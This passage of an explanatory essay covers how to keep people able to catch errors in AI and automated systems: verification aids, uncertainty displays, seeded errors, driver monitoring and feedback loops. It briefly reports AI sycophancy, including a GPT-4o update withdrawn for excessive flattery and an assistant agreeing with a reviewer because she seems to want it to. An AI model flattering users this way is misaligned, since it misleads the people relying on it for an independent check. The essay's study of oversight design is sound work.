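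The same reasoning applies to the claims reviewer in the earlier example, who skimmed because reading a draft took 50 cents of effort for a benefit to her of only 16 cents. Suppose the system now shows the customer's letter next to the draft and highlights the date it relied on. If comparing the two dates takes her only 10 cents of effort and catches the same errors, the check is worth making. If the system instead adds three paragraphs about its reasoning, reading the draft takes more effort than before. Cognitive forcing, by contrast, makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking.

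The maze is a favourable case because anyone can trace a marked path and see whether it runs into a wall. Few explanations of a medical diagnosis or a tax rule are as easy to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations rarely make a person and an AI together better than either alone, because the explanations rarely let the person verify the AI's answer. A highlighted date helps the reviewer catch only errors about dates, and it could draw attention away from a clause the system never considered.

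Citations have a similar weakness. Microsoft's guidance for product teams warns that people can trust an answer more just because it has sources. Few reviewers will open a 90-page policy document, however reassuring the link looks, but a link to the sentence that supports the answer is much quicker to check. The guidance suggests testing such aids by measuring how accurately and how fast people complete their tasks. Counting how many people liked the sources or clicked on them wouldn't show whether they caught more errors.

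Some designs leave out the recommendation. Evaluative AI, for example, presents evidence for and against each option and lets the person choose. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues developed an AI that responds to the reasons a person gives for her own decision. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that a person who answers before seeing the AI's analysis still has to reconcile it with her own. An AI that starts from her reasons avoids this, but she has to write them down. The AI may also fail to raise a possibility she hasn't thought of.

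### Displays of uncertainty

If a system reports lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong, people can use that to decide where to look. Its confidence is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, 90% of the time when it reports 90%, and so on. But good calibration isn't enough, because a system that is right about 95% of claims and reports 95% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show the reviewer which claims to check.

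The display also has to separate the likely errors from the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and a reviewer who reads them all at the same pace catches 20. The company then marks the 100 drafts the system is least sure about. She reads those closely and catches 90% of their errors, but she skims the others and catches only 10%. If the marked drafts contain 40 of the errors, she catches 37 in total. If they contain only 15, she catches 17, fewer than she did without any marks. With these invented numbers, the marked drafts have to contain at least 19 of the 50 errors for her to catch more than she did without marks.

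Trials have given mixed results. In the meal experiment, some participants immediately saw the AI's answer and explanation, along with its confidence when that confidence was low. They did not do significantly better than people who saw only the answer and explanation. A percentage may be easy to ignore, or people may not know how to use it.

Two experiments cited in Microsoft's guidance are more encouraging. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlighting parts of AI-generated code with 30 programmers. Highlighting the parts to which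 the model had assigned the lowest probability didn't help. Highlighting the parts that programmers were most likely to edit helped them finish faster and make more targeted changes. An improbable piece of code may just be an unusual variable name, so highlighting what people are likely to correct may be more useful than relying on the model's own probabilities.

An assistant that opens every answer with "I'm not sure" would give users no more help in deciding which answers to check than one that never says it. Displays of uncertainty also can't reveal mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. A reviewer may be less likely to catch those mistakes than she was without the displays, because she has learned to treat an unmarked draft as safe.

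### The assistant's own behaviour

A chatbot can express doubt, ask questions, point out what needs checking and disagree with its user. Developers control these behaviors partly through training and written instructions, so they can treat them as design choices, like a button or a delay.

Explanations phrased as questions seem promising. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements were logically valid. Participants recognized flawed statements better when an AI turned its explanation into a question than when it simply explained the flaw. For the claims reviewer, the assistant might ask, "Does the policy cover the date in the customer's letter?" instead of stating that it doesn't. But the AI in Danry's experiment was always right. The experiment showed that questions can help people follow correct reasoning, but it didn't test whether they help people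 catch the AI's errors. If the assistant misread the date, its question could mislead the reviewer as badly as a statement would.

An assistant could also adapt its warnings to what the user knows. A computer scientist can check an answer about machine learning but may not notice a mistake about medicine. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (2026), Yang and Ma gave language models written profiles of a user's strong and weak subjects, with instructions to intervene more in the weak ones. With the profile of an expert in language technology, the models added warnings or similar help to their answers to 1 of 30 computing questions and all 30 medical and legal ones. With a literature professor's profile, they intervened on all 30 computing questions and none of the 30 humanities questions.

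With the literature profile, however, the models intervened on only 22 of the 30 medical and legal questions, though a literature professor is probably no better at checking those than a computer scientist. This pilot measured what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether people would catch more errors. The method also depends on users describing their expertise accurately, so overconfident users would get the fewest warnings in the subjects where they most need them.

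Flattery can undo the benefit of answering first. Suppose the reviewer types, "This claim looks valid to me. Do you agree?" If the assistant agrees because she seems to want it to, it is only repeating her opinion. She may still treat the agreement as independent support, which is another case of correlation neglect. To avoid this, a designer can have the AI commit to an answer before it sees hers.

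In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their reliance on it. The constitution accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as having Claude write code they don't want to learn to write themselves. This standard is sensible for private projects but incomplete for the claims reviewer, because she might endorse relying on the system when a customer whose claim it wrongly refuses would not.

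OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has included a rule against flattery and automatic agreement since February 2025. Despite this rule, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o two months later because it made the model too flattering. Asking a model whether it flatters people isn't enough to test compliance. A tester could instead submit the same flawed business plan twice, once as her own and once as a competitor's, and compare the criticism. Even a model that passed might not make people more vigilant, since they may trust an honest assistant more and check it less.

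### Where to put the friction

Designers call anything that deliberately slows a user down "friction". In *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk about her work on the Duolingo English Test, Angel Ortmann Lee (2026) described two ways coding agents get friction wrong. Some return one huge change spread over many files, while others ask for approval of every file or function. She argued that both lead programmers to rubber-stamp the code.

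Suppose an agent builds a 40-file payment service. If it presents all the files at once, the programmer has to work out the whole design before she can judge any part. Rejecting the change would also throw away a lot of finished work. She is likely to approve it if it seems to run, and tell herself she will review it properly later. By then, other code may depend on it.

If the agent asks about each file separately, she gets 40 questions that she can answer quickly, but she can rarely tell from one file whether the design is right. The file that sends a charge to the bank and the file that handles timeouts may each look fine, yet together they charge the customer twice. Nearly every request is right to approve, so she learns to approve them without reading, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment seem to have done when they approved a dangerous command.

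Ortmann Lee compares a good agent to a good junior developer, who doesn't disappear for a day or interrupt every few minutes. The agent would present a plan, state its assumptions, ask about open decisions and divide the work into pieces that make sense on their own. In the first step for the payment service, the agent might say, "If a charge times out, I will try it again. Is that safe with this bank?" The programmer can answer in a minute, before any code depends on the answer. A later step could cover everything that happens when a payment fails, whichever files that involves.

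This argument is based on experience, not a trial. Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its permission prompts, which fits the argument. But plans may be wrong more often than individual commands, and participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study often accepted flawed plans. A company could test the idea by giving programmers the same agent-written code with a hidden defect, randomly assigning them to one of the three formats, and comparing how many find the defect and how long they take.

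The wording of the question matters as well. One of Duolingo's systems detects headphones during an exam, and it used to ask the reviewer only whether to flag the session. If the "headphones" were a hearing aid, the reviewer would answer no, and the system could record a correct detection as a mistake. Ortmann Lee recommends asking separately whether the system identified the object correctly and whether the test taker broke a rule. Duolingo's revised guidelines also required proctors to find evidence in the video before upholding a cheating alert. Each change gives the reviewer something specific to establish, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve".

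Friction is more practical if it applies only to the decisions that need it. If the claims reviewer had to spend an extra minute giving her own answer before seeing each of her 400 drafts, it would add six hours and 40 minutes to her day. Doing this only for the 20 refusals of more than $5,000 would add 20 minutes. The company would have to choose those cases by how much harm an error would do, and not only by the system's confidence, because the system will make some of its worst errors with high confidence. It should also include some refusals of small claims, since a few hundred dollars may matter a great deal to the customer.

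All these designs require a decision that can wait. A coding agent can pause until the programmer answers, and an insurance company can hold a refusal for a few hours. But a driver whose car is approaching a stopped truck has no time to give her own opinion first. She has to be watching already, so a design that acts only at the moment of decision is too late to help her.

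## Feedback loops that keep people ready to intervene

A driver can react to a stopped truck only if she is already watching when it appears, so the car needs a way to check whether she is watching. A feedback loop here means measuring whether a person is ready to step in, responding to the result, and measuring again. In Tempe, Uber recorded its operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, so it had only the first part of the loop.

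Nobody can observe readiness directly, so each kind of loop measures something related to it.

| Loop | What the team measures | How it responds | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention monitoring | Where the person is looking | Alerts that escalate | Partly automated cars |
| Seeded errors | The share of planted errors she catches | Feedback, training or changes to the work | Mostly airport screening, with a few tests of AI products |
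| Returned control | How well she notices failures | A spell of doing the task by hand | Flight simulations |
| Practice without the system | How well she does the task alone | More practice | Airline pilots |

Carmakers have built attention monitoring into many of their cars. A company that used returned control or regular practice with an AI assistant would be borrowing from aviation.

### Driver cameras and escalating alerts

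A driver-monitoring camera usually sits near the steering wheel and uses infrared light to work at night. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and whether her eyelids are closing. A timer starts when she looks away from the road and resets when she looks back. If the timer runs out, the car gives escalating alerts, much like the ones in the month-long Tesla study.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. If the driver looks away from the road for about five seconds, the car must prompt them to look back. If they don't, it must escalate its warnings and eventually stop. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels nearly 480 feet in five seconds. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings, has no power to set requirements, but carmakers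 want high ratings. Under the criteria it introduced in 2023, a car earns credit for detecting a single look away of three to four seconds, or shorter glances that add up to ten seconds within half a minute. Its 2026 protocols give more credit for tracking the eyes and head continuously.

These rules are mostly about where the driver looks, which isn't enough. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, until it came to a stationary car or a garbage bag that it would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Although a camera would have rated them as attentive, 21 of the 76 hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

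Alerts can also become so frequent that people ignore them, a problem called alert fatigue. Suppose a driver takes two dangerously long looks away from the road each hour, and the camera catches both but also misreads ten harmless looks, perhaps because of her sunglasses. Only one alert in six is then justified, and she will probably start dismissing them all. Waiting longer before each alert would cut the false ones but give her more time to miss something on the road. The car could instead adjust its alerts to the traffic, for example by staying silent in a stationary queue.

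Some drivers defeat the steering sensor on purpose. The Tesla drivers who held the wheel with a knee did this, and others could buy a magnetic weight called Autopilot Buddy, which made the car register a hand on the wheel. In 2018, NHTSA told its maker to stop selling it. A camera is harder to fool than a steering sensor, though a driver may still pass its checks with the brief glances that Gershon described.

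Another possible response, besides alerts, is to have the person drive while the automation acts as a backup. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues investigated a driver monitoring system for this kind of design in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*. Such designs are attractive because a person who is driving has less opportunity to stop paying attention than one who is watching a car drive itself.

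### Fake threats in airport baggage

Seeded errors test whether a person notices a problem, regardless of where she is looking. Airports have the longest experience with them. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns and other weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The idea is older than its use in airports. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspection.

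The system inserts a fake threat into the images of 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, she learns at once whether it was a fake. If it was, the fake disappears from the image and she examines the bag again. If it wasn't, someone searches the bag. The fakes counter the low-prevalence effect by making threats less rare, and they give screeners feedback that they would otherwise almost never get. In the European Union, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

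In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these fake threat images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fakes also did better in the covert tests. Those whose hit rate on fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

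So the fakes measure something real, but they overstate how well screeners perform, because screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items. Some fakes are too easy to recognize. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate how realistic 600 of the images were. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was in a bag. The researchers still advised against keeping fakes out of the trays, since screeners might then stop looking at trays carefully.

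A screener who learns to spot badly inserted pictures will have an excellent hit rate but may still miss a real gun. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the pictures. Feedback that a bag contains no fake can also mislead screeners, who may assume that it contains no threat at all. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests.

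Their data also don't show that the fakes keep screeners alert, because every screener saw them and there was no group without them for comparison.

### Seeding errors in an AI product

The Duolingo experiment applied the same method to an AI product by giving proctors fabricated cheating alerts. According to Ortmann Lee, the proctors upheld half of the false alerts, even though they had consistently scored above 90% on the company's own accuracy measures. Those routine measures had evidently missed the weakness, perhaps because they included few cases in which the AI was wrong. Anthropic's vendor also seeded an error, replacing a permission prompt with a dangerous command. Both tests measured how often people caught the errors but did not establish that repeated seeding keeps people alert.

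A company that wants to know its reviewer's catch rate has to decide how many errors to plant. The usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here n is the number of seeded errors, p is the catch rate the company expects, and m is the margin of error it will accept at 95% confidence. If it expects a catch rate of about 70% and accepts a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01, or about 81. At four seeded errors a day, that takes roughly 20 working days. A margin of 5 points would require 323 errors and about four months. The formula assumes the seeded errors are a random sample of the kinds that matter, so a test using 81 misread dates would not measure how often people catch misread policies.

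The company could collect 81 results faster by pooling them across reviewers. Six reviewers who each see four seeded errors a day will produce that many within four days, but the pooled catch rate is an average. It could look the same even if one reviewer catches nearly everything and another catches almost nothing.

Suppose the company does this with the claims reviewer. It takes old claims for which it knows the right decision and alters the drafts. After 20 days she has caught 32 of the 81 altered drafts, or 40%. Her true catch rate is probably between 29% and 51%, well below the 70% the company had hoped for.

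The company's most urgent problem is the real errors she approved in the same month. She sent back 30 drafts that turned out to be wrong. If she catches about 40% of real errors too, there were about 75, and she approved the other 45. Given the margin of error, she could have approved anywhere from about 30 to 75. The company should recheck the refusals she approved that month before it does anything about her future work.

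It can then look at which seeded errors she missed.

| Seeded error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Misread date, morning | 20 | 15 |
| Misread date, afternoon | 20 | 13 |
| Wrong policy clause, morning | 21 | 2 |
| Wrong policy clause, afternoon | 20 | 2 |

She does slightly worse on dates in the afternoon, though a difference of two could easily be chance. Clauses are a much bigger problem, and she misses them just as often when she is fresh, so a reminder to concentrate would be a poor remedy. The log shows that she opened the policy for only five of the 41 clause errors, which makes sense if the policy is 90 pages long and she has 72 seconds.

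*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025), written for teams introducing AI in the UK government and elsewhere, says people can't oversee AI properly without enough time, the right expertise, and the authority or psychological safety to challenge it. The reviewer may have the expertise but lack the time. The company could put the relevant clause next to each draft, give her fewer drafts when a refusal depends on a clause, and have a second person check the largest refusals until her results improve. Training would have been the better response if she had opened the policy every time and still missed the errors.

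Then the company measures her rate again with new errors. If she catches 57 of the next 81, her rate has risen by 31 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 15 points, so the improvement is probably real. Comparing her with reviewers who didn't get the change would make this more convincing. If her rate stays at 40%, the company can't keep relying on her review and needs another safeguard.

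Immediate feedback complicates the measurement, because a reviewer who hears about each miss as it happens may improve during the 20 days, and the average would then describe neither her old catch rate nor her new one. The company could withhold feedback during the first measurement and give it immediately after each miss from then on. It also needs to count the correct drafts she sends back, in case the feedback causes algorithm aversion. Buser and colleagues couldn't make the equivalent count at the airport, because the system recorded hits and misses but gave only totals for the other images screeners rejected.

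### Keeping seeded errors out of real decisions

A seeded error that the reviewer misses must not reach a customer. Airports prevent this because the fake item exists only in an image, and the screener looks at the real bag again afterwards. Duolingo used recordings of past exams, so the fabricated alerts couldn't affect anyone's result.

The insurance company could do the same by planting errors in closed claims and keeping a list of those claims hidden from the reviewer. The payment system would check the list and discard her decisions on those claims. Even a reliable check needs testing, though. At four a day for 250 working days, the company plants 1,000 errors a year. If she misses 600 of them and the check fails once in 200 times, three customers will be refused because of errors the company planted.

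Seeding errors is riskier with coding agents, because a defect can spread once other code depends on it. A team could plant the defect in a separate copy of the code and delete the copy after the review. Programmers would soon notice if test reviews always came from a copy with an odd name, just as screeners notice a gun on a purse. The seeded errors also have to resemble the product's current mistakes. An error typical of last year's model may stand out in the fluent output of this year's, and reviewers will then catch it without reading closely.

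This costs some money but takes little of the reviewer's time. She can read 81 drafts at her normal pace in a little over an hour and a half. If a claims expert needs 15 minutes to make each error believable, preparing all 81 drafts takes about 20 hours.

### Returning the task for a while

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether doing a task by hand makes people better at monitoring it later. Participants did three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They handled tracking and fuel themselves while automation managed the engine, and had to notice when the automation failed.

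Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. People in a second group took it over only if their monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. The task stayed automated throughout for the control groups. All the groups detected few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the manual period, the first two groups detected significantly more.

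Only the version with a standard is a feedback loop as defined here, because it measured each person before deciding what to do. But the fixed timetable worked too, so a company without a good measure of readiness could start with a timetable and add the measure later. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual spell, which is too soon to show how often people need one. It is also unclear why the spell helped. People may have learned what a failing engine looks like, or they may have just needed a change.

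Later studies have found other benefits. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites several that report better situation awareness and better-preserved skills when the automation takes on more or less of the work as conditions change. It also warns that having too little to do can be as disastrous as having too much. Hilburn points out that the evidence for better monitoring and skill retention has generally come from control and monitoring tasks. The benefit may not carry over to reading a draft decision, which is a different kind of work.

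The insurance company could give the reviewer ten claims a day without a draft. If each takes her five minutes, that is 50 minutes of work the system could have done, but the company learns how accurate she is on her own and can compare that with the AI's accuracy on the same claims. The unaided claims also break up a day of approvals. This is harder to do with drivers because each handover is risky. A car should return control only on a quiet stretch of road and well before the driver needs to do anything difficult.

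### Practice without the system

A short spell of manual work may restore attention, but it isn't enough to restore a skill that has faded. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, both in training and on ordinary flights. The agency was concerned that continuous use of the autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. The alert was advisory and left each airline to decide when hand flying was appropriate.

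However, pilots may need to practice the mental tasks of flying more than hand flying. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they had. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though they seldom used these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. The sample was small, and the experiment didn't follow the pilots over time, so it can't prove that they had once been better at these tasks.

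If the same is true of office work, a programmer gains little from typing out routine code once a week and would do better to work out why a program fails before asking the agent. Similarly, the claims reviewer should practise deciding which clause applies rather than writing the letter.

For practice to work as a feedback loop, the company has to test people without the system and act on the results. It might give each reviewer 20 closed claims every three months, with extra practice for anyone whose accuracy has dropped. Twenty claims are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not a small one, since a reviewer whose true accuracy is 80% can score anywhere from about 60% to 95% by chance. None of the studies of AI and skill loss described earlier tested regular practice as a remedy, so the case for it rests on aviation and on the general observation that people get worse at skills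 they don't use.

### Sending corrections back to the product

A company can also use what people do with the AI's output to improve the AI. Ortmann Lee warns that many products record only whether the user accepted a suggestion, so one that the user accepts and then rewrites or deletes counts as a success. She recommends recording the difference between what the AI proposed and what the user kept.

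Suppose the claims reviewer approves 970 of 1,000 drafts and, over the next week, reopens and changes 50 of them. If the company logs only her initial approvals, the AI appears to be right 97% of the time. Counting the later changes lowers that to 92%. The true rate may be lower if she missed some errors, or higher if she changed some decisions because customers sent new information after she approved the draft. The company should therefore ask her for a reason when she changes a decision, ideally by offering a short list of options so that answering takes only a few seconds.

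An insurer could also repeat the mistake Duolingo made with hearing aids, which was to confuse a wrong detection with an unwarranted action. For example, the AI might correctly detect that a customer filed two days late and draft a refusal, but the company waives the deadline because he was in hospital. If the reviewer can only approve or reject the draft, they reject it, and the log seems to show that the AI got the date wrong. Training the next version on that log may make it worse at reading dates. Asking reviewers "Is the date right?" and "Should we refuse the claim?" separately would prevent this.

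Careless approvals do similar damage. If the reviewer approves faulty drafts without reading them and the developers treat her approvals as correct answers, they train the AI to repeat the errors with more confidence. Ortmann Lee describes this as a vicious cycle, because more confident output invites less scrutiny. Developers can use seeded errors to measure how far to trust her approvals. If she catches only 40% of them, her approval is weak evidence that a draft was right. The developers also have to remove the seeded drafts before training, or the AI will learn those errors too.

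Users' questions are another source of evidence. If programmers keep asking an agent why it chose a database, the choice may be wrong or the explanation may be missing. Ortmann Lee treats such questions as possible signs of low trust or an error, but they need interpretation because curious beginners also ask many questions about good code.

Someone has to be responsible for reading this feedback. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, correcting a single output is real-time oversight, while reviewing results over days or weeks is systemic oversight. The people responsible for systemic oversight can retrain the AI or change the task, the staff or the organization. For example, a claims reviewer can't lower her own quota, and if only the engineers who build the model see the catch rate, they will probably try to fix the model even when the quota is the problem.

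### Surveillance and penalties

These feedback loops all collect information about how people work. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes is easy to justify because a distracted driver could kill someone, but it is much harder to justify pointing one at a claims reviewer all day. Seeded errors are less intrusive because they record decisions the reviewer was making anyway. They are still a secret test by her employer, so the company should tell her that it plants errors, though not which ones. Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied knew about the fakes, and the data were still informative.

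How the employer uses the results matters as much. Some airports reward or penalize screeners according to how many fakes they catch. Judging individuals this way requires far more data than most managers would expect. Buser and colleagues measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. In the earlier years, about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, the usual advice is at least 0.8. By the last half-year, when nearly everyone was scoring high, reaching 0.8 took 324 fakes, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer than that.

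The 81 seeded errors in the claims example are therefore enough to show that the reviewer needs help, but not to rank her below a colleague who caught 50%, because the gap between them could easily be chance. Penalties also give her reasons to defeat the test. She could send back every draft that looks slightly odd, which would raise her catch rate but delay many valid payments, or she and her colleagues could share tips for recognizing the seeded drafts.

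American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a gentler proposal from the consultant Leigh Coney, which is to plant errors occasionally and share anonymized results with the whole team. He would also have reviewers rate their confidence before and after they check the AI's work, and treat high confidence with low accuracy as a sign of complacency. These are suggestions for banks, not trial results. The confidence ratings would need to be paired with planted errors or other known answers, because the programmers who missed defects in the coding-agent experiment were about as confident as those who found them.

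If results are anonymous and one reviewer in ten approves everything unread, the team average will barely show it, and the customers whose claims she handles will go on losing money. A reasonable compromise might be for each reviewer to see her own results first, with a manager looking at individual figures only when a reviewer's rate stays very low over several hundred seeded errors. At four a day, a reviewer would take 81 working days to see 324 errors. The company would need to protect her customers in the meantime, perhaps with a second check on the refusals that would hurt them most.
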